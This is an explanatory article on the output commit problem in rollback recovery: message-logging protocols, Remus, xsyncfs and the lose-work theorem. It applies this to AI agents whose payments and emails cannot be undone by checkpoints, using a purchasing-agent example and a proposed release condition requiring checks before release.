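# The output commit problem for AI agents whose actions leave the system

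## What is the output commit problem, and why do AI agents have it?

The output commit problem in fault-tolerant computing is deciding when a system can safely send output to the outside world. It arises in any system that recovers from failure by returning to an earlier saved state, because this does not undo what the system has already sent. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) gives the examples of a printer, which cannot unprint a character, and a cash machine, which cannot recover money that a customer has already taken. The survey traces the problem to a 1985 paper by Robert Strom and Shaula Yemini. AI agents that send emails and pay bills now run into it too.

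Suppose a bank's computer saves a copy of its state, including every balance, at noon. This copy is called a *checkpoint*. At 12:01 a customer asks a cash machine for 200 dollars. The computer subtracts 200 from her balance and signals the machine, which pays out. At 12:02 the computer crashes and loses its working memory. It recovers by loading the noon checkpoint. Returning to an earlier saved state like this is called a *rollback*. Her balance is back at its noon value and the bank has no record of the withdrawal, but she still has the 200 dollars.

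The customer and her purse belong to the *outside world*, which is everything that cannot roll back with the system. In the survey, this mostly means input and output devices. For an AI agent, it means the people who get its emails, the banks that move its money, the readers of what it publishes and other firms' servers.

Since the system cannot reach into the purse afterwards, the remedy has to come before the cash goes out. Elnozahy and colleagues state the condition this way: before a system sends an output, it must make sure that it can recover the state behind that output, whatever fails next. The bank's computer could meet the condition by writing the withdrawal to *stable storage*, meaning storage that survives every failure the system is designed to tolerate, and only then signalling the machine. A crash at 12:02 would then do no harm, because the recovered records would include the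 withdrawal. The decision that an output may leave is the *output commit*. The time between issuing the output and letting it go is the *hold*, and letting it go is the *release*. (Systems that log their messages can meet the condition without saving a full checkpoint for every output.)

Messages between two parts of the same system are easier to handle. If one process rolls back to a point before it sent a message, the receiving process can roll back to a point before the message arrived, and the two agree again. Recovery theory rules out only states in which a message has been received but not sent. But the outside world cannot roll back. Elnozahy and colleagues model it as a special process that never fails, stores nothing for recovery and takes no part in it. Input poses a related problem because the outside world may be unable to resend it, so many systems save each incoming message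 before the program acts on it.

Database designers had met the same problem by 1981. In *The Transaction Concept*, Gray (1981) considered what a system can do when a transaction, a group of changes that must happen completely or not at all, fails. The system can ignore writes to scratch files and undo changes to database records, but it can do nothing about the actions Gray called "real", such as those of cash dispensers and airplane wings. Gray's rule was to record a real action and perform it only once the transaction commits. After the commit, a firm can only offset a mistake with another transaction, which Gray called a compensating transaction. If it has underpaid somebody, for example, it runs one that pays the rest.

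### Agents and tool calls

A language model on its own produces text. It becomes an agent when software around it turns some of that text into actions. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency NIST, describes an AI agent system as at least one generative model plus software that equips the model with tools.

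The model uses a tool by making a *tool call*, which is a structured request, for example the name of a payment function with an amount and an account number. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model never runs anything itself. Other software carries out the request and adds the result to the conversation, which is the input for the model's next step. This loop can go on for a long time. When NIST launched a standards initiative for agents, it wrote that they can now work for hours on their own, manage emails and calendars, and shop for goods.

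Some tool calls involve only the agent's own working state (its conversation and the files it is working on). Others have an *effect*: they change something outside that state or disclose something to someone there. NIST uses a similar idea, "external state", to define which agents it is concerned with, and it has asked industry what progress anyone has made in undoing or rolling back an agent's unwanted actions.

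Rolling back an agent does not unsend its emails. A rollback replaces the agent's conversation and files with saved copies. The model requested the email in that conversation, but mail software then passed it to the recipient's mail server, which belongs to somebody else. The checkpoint contains nothing from that server, and restoring the checkpoint changes nothing there. The rollback does remove the agent's own record that it sent the email. Google's *Rewind sessions for agents*, the documentation for one such feature, states that restoring any outside system is the developer's job. It also states that after a rewind the software leaves the undone requests out of the model's input, so that the model "effectively forgets" them.

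A more thorough checkpoint does not change this. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, examined 12 systems that checkpoint agents. Some save the conversation and the progress of the task, some save the project files, and some save a whole virtual machine with its memory and running programs. To compare them, Wu and colleagues wrote down what an agent system consists of after a rollback:

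- the components that the checkpoint covers, in their saved state;
- the components that it does not cover, in whatever state the recovery happens to leave them;
- the outside world, in its state at the moment of the rollback.

A checkpoint of the whole machine can empty the second item, but the third remains, and it is later in time than the first. The agent resumes with an old memory in a world that has since changed, and the two may never have existed together in any run without a failure. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats this limit of agent checkpoints as a case of the classic output commit problem. The match is close, with the mail server in the role of the cash machine.

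Whether an action's effects fall outside the system therefore depends on what the rollback covers as well as on the kind of action. A note that an agent writes to a database is inside the system if the operator restores the database along with the agent, but outside it if another firm runs the database. Even on one computer, a rollback can miss some changes. For example, the checkpoints of Anthropic's coding agent cover edits it makes with its file-editing tools but not file changes it makes by running a shell command.

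### A purchasing agent

For example, a company might use an agent to handle its purchases. On Monday morning the company saves a checkpoint of the agent's conversation, its files and the company ledger. The agent then reads a supplier's invoice, enters the purchase in the ledger, pays 50,000 dollars to the account printed on the invoice, and emails the supplier a confirmation. On Thursday the supplier writes to ask where its money is. The bank details on the invoice were wrong, and the money went to a stranger.

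| Step | Where it happens | After a rollback to Monday's checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice | Inside: the agent's conversation | The agent has not read it yet |
| Update the ledger | Inside: the ledger, which the company restores together with the agent | The entry disappears |
| Pay 50,000 dollars | Outside: the banks | The money stays in the wrong account |
| Email the confirmation | Outside: the supplier's mailbox | The supplier still has the email |

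The first two steps stay inside the company. Reading the invoice sends nothing to anyone, since the company already holds the file. The ledger entry has an effect, because other staff may consult the ledger, but the company can undo it. The payment and the email go to people outside the company.

Suppose that on Thursday the company rolls the agent back. Before the rollback, the ledger was wrong because it recorded a payment to the supplier that the supplier never got. It is still wrong, because it now records no payment while the bank statement shows 50,000 dollars leaving. The agent's working state has also lost the conversation in which it chose the account. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep state over long periods, argues that an outside commitment must remain traceable to the internal state that authorised it. The rollback has removed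 that link for a payment that somebody now needs to trace.

The agent could also repeat the mistake. When it starts again on Monday morning, the invoice is still unpaid and still has the wrong account number. Zheng and colleagues describe a smaller case, in which the software crashes after a 500-dollar transfer and restores the agent to a point before it. The agent sends the money again, and the payee ends up with 1,000 dollars.

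The company can only compensate, in Gray's sense, by asking the bank to recall the money and telling the supplier in writing that the confirmation was false. Both are new actions, and the recall succeeds only if the bank cooperates and the stranger has not spent the money. The company would still have to do this with better recovery software. None of the agent recovery systems that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares removes the need to reconcile released effects with the services that received them.

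### Release now or wait

The company could have held the payment and the email. While an action is on hold, an error in it is easy to fix. The company cancels the request, corrects the account number and issues it again, and no outsider learns of the error. Once the action is released, any uncaught error reaches people who had no say in it. The supplier in the example may have shipped the goods because of the confirmation.

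Agents go wrong often enough for this to matter. Wu and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of enterprises in which 79% of respondents had reversed an action by an agent and 42% reported losing revenue because of agent failures. These figures are second-hand, and "reversed" could mean anything from restoring a file to asking a customer to return money, so they are better evidence that reversals are common than that they work.

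Holding actions before release mostly delays correct ones. Software cannot hold only the wrong payments, because if it knew which ones were wrong it would not issue them. Gray estimated that even in a very carefully managed system, at least one transaction in 100 would fail through a data-entry or authorisation error. His figure describes human operators in the 1970s, not present-day agents, but it can serve as an illustration. At that error rate, a company that makes 2,000 payments a month and holds them all delays 1,980 good payments for a chance to stop 20 bad ones. Some of the 1,980 will miss a due date or a discount. The agent also cannot truthfully confirm a payment that has not gone out, so it has to hold the confirmation email and any other step that needs the bank's receipt.

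Waiting also doesn't find errors by itself. In the example, the supplier exposed the mistake by asking for its money when it didn't arrive. If the company had held the payment until Thursday and then released it, the 50,000 dollars would still have gone to the stranger, three days later. The hold would have helped only if somebody had used it to check the payment, say by comparing the account number with the one on the supplier's earlier invoices or by phoning the supplier.

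The bank's computer in the cash machine example only had to guard against a crash, and it could stop waiting once stable storage confirmed that the withdrawal was recorded. The purchasing agent never crashed, and a checkpoint would save a wrong account number just as it would a right one. The agent's operator needs some other signal that a payment is safe to send, and how long to wait for that signal depends on how soon such a mistake would be discovered.

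## How did message-logging systems decide when output could leave?

A single computer can guard against crashes by saving its state to stable storage before it releases an output. This is harder when several computers produce an output together. Before a cash machine pays out, one of the bank's computers may read the request, another may check the balance and a third may signal the machine. If only the third saves its state and the balance computer crashes, the bank can be left with no record of a withdrawal it has paid. From the 1980s on, researchers designed protocols that specify what each computer must save before an output leaves, and they tried to keep the wait short. Elnozahy and colleagues compare these protocols in their survey.

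### Processes, failures and consistent states

The survey's model has a fixed number of *processes* (running programs, possibly on different computers) that communicate only by sending messages. They also exchange messages with the *outside world process*. Any ordinary process can fail by stopping and losing its working memory, but it does nothing wrong before it stops. This fault model is called *fail-stop*.

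What counts as stable storage depends on which failures the system is meant to survive. If at most one process will ever fail, another process's working memory is enough. If computers crash but come back with their disks intact, each can use its own disk. If a computer may be permanently lost, the data has to be stored elsewhere, for example in a file system that keeps copies on several machines.

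A *global state* consists of the states of all the processes and of the channels between them. It is *consistent* if every message it shows as received is also shown as sent. A message shown as sent but not received causes no inconsistency, because it may still be travelling. After a failure, the recovery protocol has to bring the processes back to a consistent global state. The system may never have been in that exact state before, as long as a run without failures could have produced it and it agrees with what the outside world has already seen.

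The survey takes that last requirement from Strom and Yemini's 1985 paper. The requirement implies the output commit rule, under which a system must be able to recover the state that produced an output before the output leaves.

Elnozahy and colleagues measure the overhead of obeying this rule by latency and slowdown. For output, latency is how long the system holds it. For input, latency is the time between the outside world sending a message and a process using it. Slowdown is the extra work the system does to keep its state consistent with the messages it has exchanged with the outside world. A protocol can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

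### Replaying a process from a log

A system could obey the rule by taking a checkpoint before every output, but checkpoints take time and storage. Logging protocols avoid most of them by making a crashed process repeat what it did. If a program starts from the same state and receives the same inputs at the same points, it will do the same things again. Only *nondeterministic events*, such as the arrival of a message, input from outside or a hardware interrupt, can turn out differently the second time. Each one starts a *state interval*, which lasts until the next such event. Everything within the interval is fixed, so sending a message is not a nondeterministic event.

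Suppose a man and a woman share an account that holds 200 dollars, and each asks a different cash machine for 200 dollars at the same moment. The process that checks balances approves whichever request reaches it first and refuses the other. Her request arrives first, and she gets the money. The program doesn't determine that order, so if the process crashes and restarts from an earlier checkpoint, his request might arrive first. The process would then approve his withdrawal and refuse hers, although she has already left with the cash.

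The system can prevent this by recording that her request came first. A nondeterministic event's *determinant* is the record of what the system needs to replay it. *Rollback-Recovery*, a set of university lecture slides, lists four items in the determinant of a message's arrival: the receiver, the message's position in the receiver's order of arrivals, the sender, and the message's position in the sender's order of sending. The message's content can come from the sender, which may have kept a copy or may produce the message again when it replays its own execution.

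To recover, a process loads its latest checkpoint and replays the logged events in their original order until it reaches its pre-crash state or reaches an event whose determinant is missing.

Message-logging systems rely on the *piecewise deterministic assumption* that they can identify every nondeterministic event and log enough to replay it. How far this holds depends on the implementation. When a program asks for the time of day, the system can log the answer and return it again during replay. When a program asks for memory, the system has to log the request and repeat it during replay with the same result, which can be very complex. Programs whose threads share memory are difficult to replay because the result may depend on which thread reached a memory location first. One way to replay interrupts at the same points is to count the instructions that the program executes between them.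 An implementation of this described in the survey had less than 6% overhead on a variety of programs.

### What an output depends on

An output can depend on events in several processes. The survey describes this with three definitions for an event *e*:

- Depend(*e*) is the set of processes that *e* has affected, meaning the process where it occurred and any process that it has influenced since, directly or through others.
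- Log(*e*) is the set of processes that hold a copy of its determinant in working memory.
- Stable(*e*) is true once the determinant is on stable storage.

Logging protocols aim to satisfy the following condition for every event:

not Stable(*e*) ⇒ Depend(*e*) ⊆ Log(*e*)

Until it is on stable storage, every process affected by the event must hold a copy of the determinant. If some of those processes crash, a survivor can supply the determinant. If all of them crash, the event may turn out differently the second time, but no surviving process depends on the original outcome. Violating this rule would leave an *orphan*, a surviving process that must also roll back because its state depends on an event the system can no longer reproduce.

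The output commit rule follows from applying the same condition to the outside world process. Once an output leaves, the outside world depends on every event that led to it. The outside world process cannot store anything for recovery, so it can never belong to Log(*e*), and the condition can hold only if Stable(*e*) is true for all those events. The determinants of those events must therefore be on stable storage before the output leaves, unless a checkpoint already covers the events.

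### Four ways to commit an output

Coordinated checkpointing keeps no log. A process that rolls back may do something different the second time, so the system has to include the state behind an output in a checkpoint before releasing it. A checkpoint of one process is not enough. Suppose the process that signals the cash machine saves a state in which it has received the approval. If the balance process then crashes and returns to a state before it sent the approval, the two states are inconsistent, and the signalling process has to roll back past a payout that has already happened. The system therefore needs a global checkpoint, a set of checkpoints from all the processes that form a consistent state. The simplest procedure has four steps:

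1. A coordinator takes a checkpoint and asks every other process to do the same.
2. Each process stops, clears the messages still in its channels, saves a tentative checkpoint and reports back.
3. When all the reports are in, the coordinator tells everyone to commit.
4. Each process replaces its old checkpoint with the new one and resumes.

The output and every process wait until all of this is finished. Better versions let processes keep running, or involve only those that have communicated with the initiator, directly or through others, since the last checkpoint. The output still has to wait until every participating process has saved its state.

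Output commit is harder when each process takes checkpoints independently. The processes must then work out together which of their checkpoints form a consistent set, and there may be no recent set because each rollback can force another (the domino effect). The survey's text describes this approach as unsuitable for frequent output, but its comparison table lists output commit as not possible.

*Pessimistic logging* assumes that a crash could follow any event. Each process writes a nondeterministic event's determinant to stable storage before the event may affect anything. When a process has an output to send, the determinants of all the events the output depends on are already in stable storage, so the process can release it immediately without coordinating with other processes. However, every process has to wait for a write at every nondeterministic event, even if no output follows.

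A milder version lets a process act on several events and write their determinants together before it next sends a message. This reduces the number of writes but does not shorten the hold on output, because the write may now come just before the output. *Sender-based message logging*, another variant, keeps determinants in the sender's working memory instead of stable storage. The receiver reports the order of arrival to the sender, which adds it to its copy of the message. This method tolerates only one failure at a time.

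With *optimistic logging*, a process keeps determinants in working memory and writes them to stable storage in the background, so no process has to wait during normal operation. This assumes that the write will finish before a crash. When it does not, the system has to find the orphans and roll them back. Rolling back is acceptable among the processes but not for the outside world, so before a process releases an output, it must write its own determinants, get every other process on which the output depends to write theirs, and wait until all of them have confirmed.

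Processes attach dependency information to their messages so that they know which other processes to ask. In one scheme, each message carries only the number of the sender's current state interval, so a receiver learns about its direct senders but not about the processes those senders depend on. In another, each process keeps a list with one entry for every process in the system, giving the latest interval of that process on which its own state depends. Attaching this list makes messages longer but output commit faster.

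In *causal logging*, each message carries the determinants it depends on that are not yet on stable storage, and the receiver keeps them. A process therefore holds every determinant that its state depends on, except those already on stable storage. To send an output, it writes the determinants it holds to stable storage and then releases the output, without coordinating with other processes.

The messages grow, but a sender can limit this by leaving out determinants the receiver already has. If the system needs to survive at most *f* simultaneous failures, a determinant counts as stable once *f* + 1 processes hold it in memory. When *f* is smaller than the number of processes, the system uses stable storage only for checkpoints. The main drawback is that recovery is more complex than under pessimistic logging, because a failed process has to collect the determinants it needs for replay from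 the other processes.

### A timing example

Process P0 reads the customer's request and sends a message to P1. P1 checks her balance and sends a message to P2, which produces the output by signalling the cash machine. The customer's request is external input, which P0 has already logged. This example assumes illustrative times of 5 ms for a log write, 1 ms for a message and 500 ms for a checkpoint, and that computation takes no time.

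Two nondeterministic events lie behind the payout: the arrival of the request at P1 and the arrival of the approval at P2.

- Under pessimistic logging, P1 writes its determinant before acting on the request, and P2 writes its own before acting on the approval. That adds 10 ms along the path and nothing at the output.
- Under optimistic logging, neither process waits along the path. At the output, P2 asks P1 to write its determinant: 1 ms for the question, 5 ms for the write and 1 ms for the answer. P2 writes its own determinant in the meantime, so the output waits 7 ms.
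- Under causal logging, P1's message to P2 already contains the determinant of the first event. P2 writes both determinants together, which takes 5 ms.
- Under coordinated checkpointing, all three processes save their states at the same time, and the output waits about 500 ms.

| Protocol | What must be on stable storage before release | Whom P2 asks | Who waits | Added along the path | Added at the output |
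|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic logging | Both determinants, each written on arrival | Nobody | P1 and P2, at every arrival | 10 ms | 0 ms |
| Optimistic logging | Both determinants | P1 | The output, for P1's answer | 0 ms | 7 ms |
| Causal logging | Both determinants, in one write by P2 | Nobody | The output, for P2's write | 0 ms | 5 ms |
| Coordinated checkpointing | A checkpoint of every process | P0 and P1 | The output, and in the simplest version every process | 0 ms | About 500 ms |

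The messages take 2 ms in every case, so the cash comes out after 12 ms with pessimistic logging, 9 ms with optimistic logging, 7 ms with causal logging and about half a second with checkpointing.

The differences depend on how many events led to each output. If P1 produced the output itself, only one determinant would be involved, and all three logging protocols would add 5 ms. If the request passed through ten receiving processes in a row, pessimistic logging would add 50 ms. Optimistic logging would still add about 7 ms, because the nine other processes could write at the same time, but one slow process among them would delay the output. Causal logging would still add 5 ms. Optimistic and causal logging are therefore better suited to long computations with few outputs, and offer little benefit to a service that answers each request after a single step.

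### What the survey concluded

Elnozahy and colleagues classify output commit as a local decision under pessimistic and causal logging. Optimistic logging and coordinated checkpointing both need coordination among processes. Their comparison leaves out the slowdown during normal operation. Several studies had found that checkpoint frequency, machine speed and the speed of writing to stable storage mattered more than the choice of protocol.

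By 2002 the reasons for logging had also changed. When researchers designed many of these protocols in the 1980s, communication between computers had a high overhead, and logging let processes avoid coordinating their checkpoints. Networks and processors then became much faster while stable storage did not, so coordination added little overhead by comparison. The survey concludes that the reason to log was now fast interaction with the outside world. It favours combining coordinated checkpoints, which keep recovery simple, with logging, which lets output leave quickly.

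Causal logging has the shortest total in the example, but every commercial implementation of message logging that the survey found was pessimistic. Engineers accepted a delay at every event so that a crashed process could recover from its own log, without any other process having to roll back or help. Even so, the survey found very few commercial systems with any form of rollback recovery for distributed programs, and it suggests that the main reason was the difficulty of implementing recovery.

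### Running ahead of the output

The system can hold a program's output in a buffer while the program continues, then release the output once the state that produced it is safe. Two later systems did this, one for whole computers and the other for files.

Cully, Lefebvre and colleagues (2008), in *Remus*, protected a server against the loss of the machine it runs on. The server runs inside a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software whose entire state other software can copy. Remus sends copies to a second physical machine many times a second. Cully and colleagues rejected replay as impractical, especially on machines with several processors, where a log would have to capture the order in which the processors use shared memory. They accepted that a server returning to a checkpoint might produce different output the second time. Remus therefore has to hold every outgoing network packet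 until the checkpoint behind it is safe. It repeats a cycle of four steps:

1. Pause the server briefly and copy whatever has changed in its memory into a buffer, then let it run on.
2. Send the copy to the backup machine, which keeps it in memory.
3. When the backup has the complete checkpoint, including changes to the disk, it sends an acknowledgement.
4. Release the packets that the server produced before that checkpoint.

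In the survey's terms, this is checkpointing with another machine's memory as stable storage, which is enough if only one machine fails. Incoming packets reach the server immediately. If the first machine fails, the outgoing packets in its buffer are lost before they are sent. Other computers on the network treat this as ordinary packet loss, which common network protocols repair by resending.

Cully and colleagues tested this by cutting the network connection twice at each of the four steps while the server compiled the Linux kernel and drew graphics on another computer's screen. Each time, the backup took over after about a second, the graphics continued, and the compilation finished. Remus handles only fail-stop failures, and its checkpoints also copy any application error to the backup.

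The protection slowed programs considerably. Compiling the kernel took 31% longer with 10 checkpoints a second, 52% longer with 20, 80% longer with 30 and 103% longer with 40. In SPECweb, a standard test for web servers, the protected server reached just over a quarter of its normal performance, and Cully and colleagues attribute most of the additional loss to the hold on outgoing packets. The server changed its memory so fast that sending a checkpoint sometimes took more than 100 ms. When set to 40 checkpoints a second, Remus achieved about 23, or one every 43 ms on average.

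More frequent checkpoints shorten the hold on output but slow the server down, so improving one of the survey's two measures here worsens the other. During a long compilation, hardly anyone outside is waiting for output, so most of the frequent checkpoints have no benefit.

*Rethink the Sync* (Nightingale, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2006) had already shown how to avoid such waste when programs save files. An operating system usually keeps newly written data in memory for some seconds before putting it on disk. This is fast, but after a power failure a user may lose work that the screen reported as saved. Making the program wait for the disk at every write is safe, but it slowed some of the paper's tests by a factor of more than 100. The paper's solution, *external synchrony*, guarantees to the people and machines that observe the computer, but not to the program, that data reported as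 saved is on disk. The program may continue before its data reaches the disk, as long as nobody outside can tell.

The file system xsyncfs lets a program continue immediately after a write, but marks it as depending on data that is not yet on disk. Another program on the same computer gets the same mark if it reads what the marked program wrote or shares memory with it. When a marked program sends something to the screen or the network, the operating system buffers the output, starts writing the data to disk at once, and releases the output when the write is complete. If there is no output, xsyncfs writes to disk only every five seconds and can combine many changes in one write.

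To test the guarantee, Nightingale and colleagues ran a program that wrote to a file and reported each write to a second computer, then cut the power. The standard Linux file system, ext3, could lose writes that the second computer had already recorded, unless it forced the disk to empty its temporary memory. Xsyncfs preserved every reported write.

Xsyncfs was only slightly slower than the fast but unsafe version of ext3. It came within 7% of ext3's speed in a test that created, changed and deleted thousands of small files, and within 3% when compiling a large program. A web server's throughput stayed within 8%. The average request took at most 33 ms longer, less than the 50 ms that Nightingale and colleagues cite as the threshold of human perception. But for the smallest files, that was an increase from 64 to 97 ms, and a program that makes hundreds of such requests one after another would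 lose several seconds.

They also measured how much of the gain came from waiting for an output before writing to disk. Compared with a version that started writing after every change, the output-triggered version completed 35% more database transactions with one client and ran the small-file test 14% faster. It made no difference for the web server, which sends output almost constantly. These overheads are not directly comparable with those of Remus, which also preserves the contents of memory and survives the loss of the whole machine. But both systems lost the most performance relative to unprotected operation in the web server tests, where nearly everything the program does leads to output.

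A system can also hold output less often by treating fewer messages as output. In the database test, the client ran on the same computer as the database. A database normally has to put each transaction on disk before it replies, because it cannot track what the client does with the reply. Xsyncfs could pass the reply on immediately because it also tracked the client and could hold anything the client tried to send out. With one client, the database completed three times as many transactions on xsyncfs as on ext3 with comparable safety. The advantage shrank to 22% with 20 clients and disappeared with 32, because the database could then group transactions from different clients itself.

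Remus did not distinguish protected machines from others, so it held back packets between two protected servers just as it did packets to any other machine. Cully and colleagues proposed checkpointing groups of servers together, so that only messages leaving a group would have to wait.

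## Why is a saved state not enough when the agent's decision may be wrong?

Message-logging protocols, Remus and xsyncfs all release an output once the system can recover the state that produced it. A purchasing agent that is about to pay 50,000 dollars to the wrong account can meet this condition, because a checkpoint saves the account number whether or not it is correct.

The company needs a state behind the payment that nobody will later find to be wrong. This is a separate condition from the state being saved, since a wrong decision can stay on disk for years and a crash can erase a correct one that exists only in working memory. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* makes the same distinction for stored data. An integrity check can show that an item has not changed since the agent stored it, but whether the item is right also depends on its source and meaning.

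### What the fail-stop assumption guaranteed

Classical theory could leave out the second condition because it assumed fail-stop components. *Fail-Stop Processors* (Schlichting and Schneider, 1983) describes a processor that halts after any internal failure, before the effects become visible. Schneider's *Byzantine Generals in Action* lists two more properties, that other processors can detect the halt and that part of the failed processor's storage stays undamaged and readable.

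An agent that pays the wrong account lacks the first two properties, because it keeps working and no other component detects the mistake. Its storage survives, but with the error in it. The wrong payment is a *silent error*, a wrong decision or result that raises no alarm when it occurs.

Elnozahy and colleagues explicitly exclude faults beyond the fail-stop model from their survey. After a silent error, two of the guarantees they describe fail, and the others still hold but no longer protect the company.

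| Guarantee under fail-stop | After a silent error |
|---|---|
| Output commit: the system can recover the state behind every released output | Holds, but the recovered state contains the error |
| Correct recovery: the system's state agrees with what the outside world saw before the failure | Holds. The ledger and the bank both show the payment, right or wrong |
| Replay: a process repeats what it did before the crash | Holds, and repeats the error |
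| Consistency: the recovered state could have occurred in a correct run without failures | Lapses. Every received message still has a sender, but a correct run would not contain the wrong decision |
| Garbage collection: the system may delete everything older than its latest consistent set of checkpoints | Lapses. The only checkpoint without the error may be among those it deletes |

One could object that the run in the fourth row was correct, because the model's software ran exactly as its developers built it. The guarantee then still holds, but it covers only the program's execution, and the company cares about the payment.

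The last row also means that the newest checkpoint is no longer the obvious place to restart. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that edits a document. Checkpoint A holds an approved version, and the later checkpoint B holds an edit that failed a required check. If a tool call then fails, a system that restores the newest state returns to B. A may also be unsuitable if its approval has since expired. In the paper's file-editing tests, a system could accurately restore a rejected version, repair it and finish the task, so neither the accuracy of the restoration nor the final result revealed the bad starting point. Zhang and Liu supplied the rules for what counted as rejected, so the tests do not show how often this happens in practice.

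### Save-work and lose-work

A program can go wrong, keep running for a while and then crash. This case falls between a clean crash and a silent error. Lowell, Chandra and Chen (2000), in *Exploring Failure Transparency and the Limits of Generic Recovery*, call it a *propagation failure*, because bad data can spread through the program's memory, to other processes or onto stable storage before the crash. They asked when a recovery system that knows nothing about a program can hide that program's failures from the user, and derived two requirements for doing so.

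The first, *save-work*, restates the output commit rule. If a nondeterministic event leads to an output, the process where the event occurred must save its state between the event and the output. Without that save, the event could turn out differently after a crash and contradict the output, as in the example of two people withdrawing from one account. The same rule applies if the event leads to a save by another process, which could otherwise become an orphan.

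The second requirement, *lose-work*, is that the system must not save its state at a point from which the program may be unable to avoid the same crash. Suppose two messages arrive in an unusual order, which leads a program to clear too much memory. It erases the address of some data and crashes later when it tries to use that address. If the system saves after the erasure, every recovery starts without the address. If it saves after the messages arrive but before the erasure, the program will erase the address again, because every step after the messages arrive is deterministic. The program can avoid the crash only by restarting from a state saved before the messages arrived, since they may arrive in a different order the second time.

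Some nondeterministic events offer no such hope. Lowell and colleagues call an event *fixed* if it is likely to turn out the same after recovery, such as a user's input or a write that fails because the disk is full. Message order and the timing of input are *transient*. If someone knew every possible crash of a program, they could find the stretches where saving is unsafe, called *dangerous paths*, by working backwards:

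1. Mark every event that crashes the program.
2. Mark an event if everything that can happen next already has a mark.
3. Mark an event if at least one of the things that can happen next has a mark and is a fixed event.

By the lose-work theorem, general-purpose recovery from propagation failures is guaranteed to be possible if and only if the program never saves its state on a dangerous path. Whether a path is dangerous depends on where the crash lies relative to the transient events before it, regardless of where the original bug is.

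The two requirements conflict when an output falls on a dangerous path. Suppose a transient event sends a program towards a bug, and the program triggers the bug, sends a correct output, and then crashes. Save-work requires a save between the transient event and the output, but lose-work forbids any save between the transient event and the crash. Systems that log every nondeterministic event, such as sender-based message logging, always violate lose-work in this case, because recovering from the log repeats the transient event with the same result.

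### How often real faults cause the conflict

Lowell and colleagues put programming errors into the source code of the text editor nvi and the database postgres. They deleted lines, skipped initialisations and corrupted memory, among other things, and collected about 50 crashes for each of seven types of error. The recovery system saved the program's state just before each output, which is the best policy for avoiding lose-work violations in single-process programs.

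In 37% of nvi's crashes and 33% of postgres's, the system had saved the state after the error had taken effect. When the researchers switched the error off during recovery and let the program continue, it recovered only in the runs with no such save. Corrupted data in the heap, the memory that a program requests as it runs, led to a bad save in 83% of nvi's crashes and 92% of postgres's, but a missing initialisation did so in only 4% and 6%.

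Lowell and colleagues estimate that the requirements conflict in about 90% of application crashes, but in most of those crashes recovery would fail even without saves. The estimate combines these measurements with earlier studies of the bug reports for Apache, GNOME and MySQL, in which only 5–15% of bugs depended on a transient event. The rest recur on every run, so their dangerous path reaches back to the start of the program. Taking the upper figure, 15% of crashes are avoidable in principle, and the system keeps the chance to avoid them in at most 65% of those cases, or about 10% of all crashes. In the 85% with repeatable bugs, saving does no harm, because a restart from the beginning would also fail. The saves ruin recovery in only about 5% of all crashes. Lowell and colleagues also call it somewhat questionable to apply the bug distribution of three programs to two others.

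Recovery worked much better after faults in the operating system. In about 350 induced crashes per program, nvi failed to recover from 15% and postgres from 3%. Many of these faults stopped the machine before they affected the program's data, which is close to fail-stop behaviour.

Agents resemble programs that produce wrong output without crashing, which Lowell and colleagues mostly left out of their study. They assumed that a program fails before it gives wrong output, and they counted only runs that crashed. In a further 7–9% of runs, the program gave wrong output without crashing, so nothing would have triggered recovery.

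### The purchasing agent's dangerous path

In the purchasing example, the invoice itself had the wrong account number. Reading it is a fixed event, since the agent will find the same number every time it restarts. The error behaves like a repeatable bug, and restoring a checkpoint won't help until somebody corrects the invoice.

Suppose instead that the invoice was right and the model misread a digit. Language models usually choose their output partly at random, so a second reading might come out right, and the misreading is closer to a transient event. But save-work requires the company to save the conversation before the payment leaves on Monday, and by then the conversation contains the misread number. If the company also logs the model's outputs to replay them after a crash, each replay reproduces the misreading.

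The dangerous paths that Lowell and colleagues describe end in a crash, but in this example the mistake surfaces on Thursday, when the supplier asks for payment. Every checkpoint the company takes between the misreading and Thursday contains the wrong number but looks the same as a good one at the time.

The company could keep its old checkpoints and on Thursday return to the one from before the misreading. This goes beyond Lowell and colleagues' model, in which a process returns to its last saved state. Returning to it gives the agent another chance to read the number correctly, but violates save-work, because the restored agent has no record of a payment the bank has already made. With enough old checkpoints, the company can choose which requirement to break. It can satisfy both only if it finds the error before releasing the payment.

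*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* analyses 95 failed runs, which give some idea of how often a restart would repeat an agent's error. Of these, 40 began with a wrong decision despite adequate information and 25 with something an agent made up. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the error was in the plan, the task description or a rule for when to stop, so a restored agent would have repeated it. These are a language model's judgements from reading the records, and nobody restored the agents and ran them again. Almost none of the runs changed anything in an outside system, so the figures do not cover cases like the payment.

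### A release condition for wrong decisions

To state what the company should wait for, it helps to have a name for everything that led to an output. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, a paper on a runtime that holds agents' actions for checking, treat an agent's run as a history *H* of events, such as observations, decisions, tool calls and approvals. One event influences another if its information or state affects what the other contains or how it turns out. The *dependency set* of an effect *s* contains every event that influenced it, directly or through others:

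Dep<sub>H</sub>(*s*) = { *e* : *e* influenced *s* through one or more steps }

This set contains the events that an effect depends on, whereas the survey's Depend(*e*) contains the processes that an event has affected. For the payment, the set includes the arrival of the invoice, the model's reading of it, the decision to pay and the tool call with the amount and account number. The confirmation email depends on most of the same events, so a misread number can make both the payment and the email wrong.

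The classical condition allows the release of *s* once every nondeterministic event in Dep<sub>H</sub>(*s*) is on stable storage or a checkpoint covers it. An agent that can make silent errors needs two further conditions. At the time of release:

1. the system can recover every event in Dep<sub>H</sub>(*s*), as before;
2. a person or a check has judged every event in Dep<sub>H</sub>(*s*) to be correct;
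3. the probability that at least one of these judgements is mistaken is no greater than a stated limit, *ε*.

The operator chooses *ε* for each kind of effect and sets it lower for a large payment than for a meeting reminder. Classical systems also accept some risk, because stable storage survives only the failures its designers chose to tolerate.

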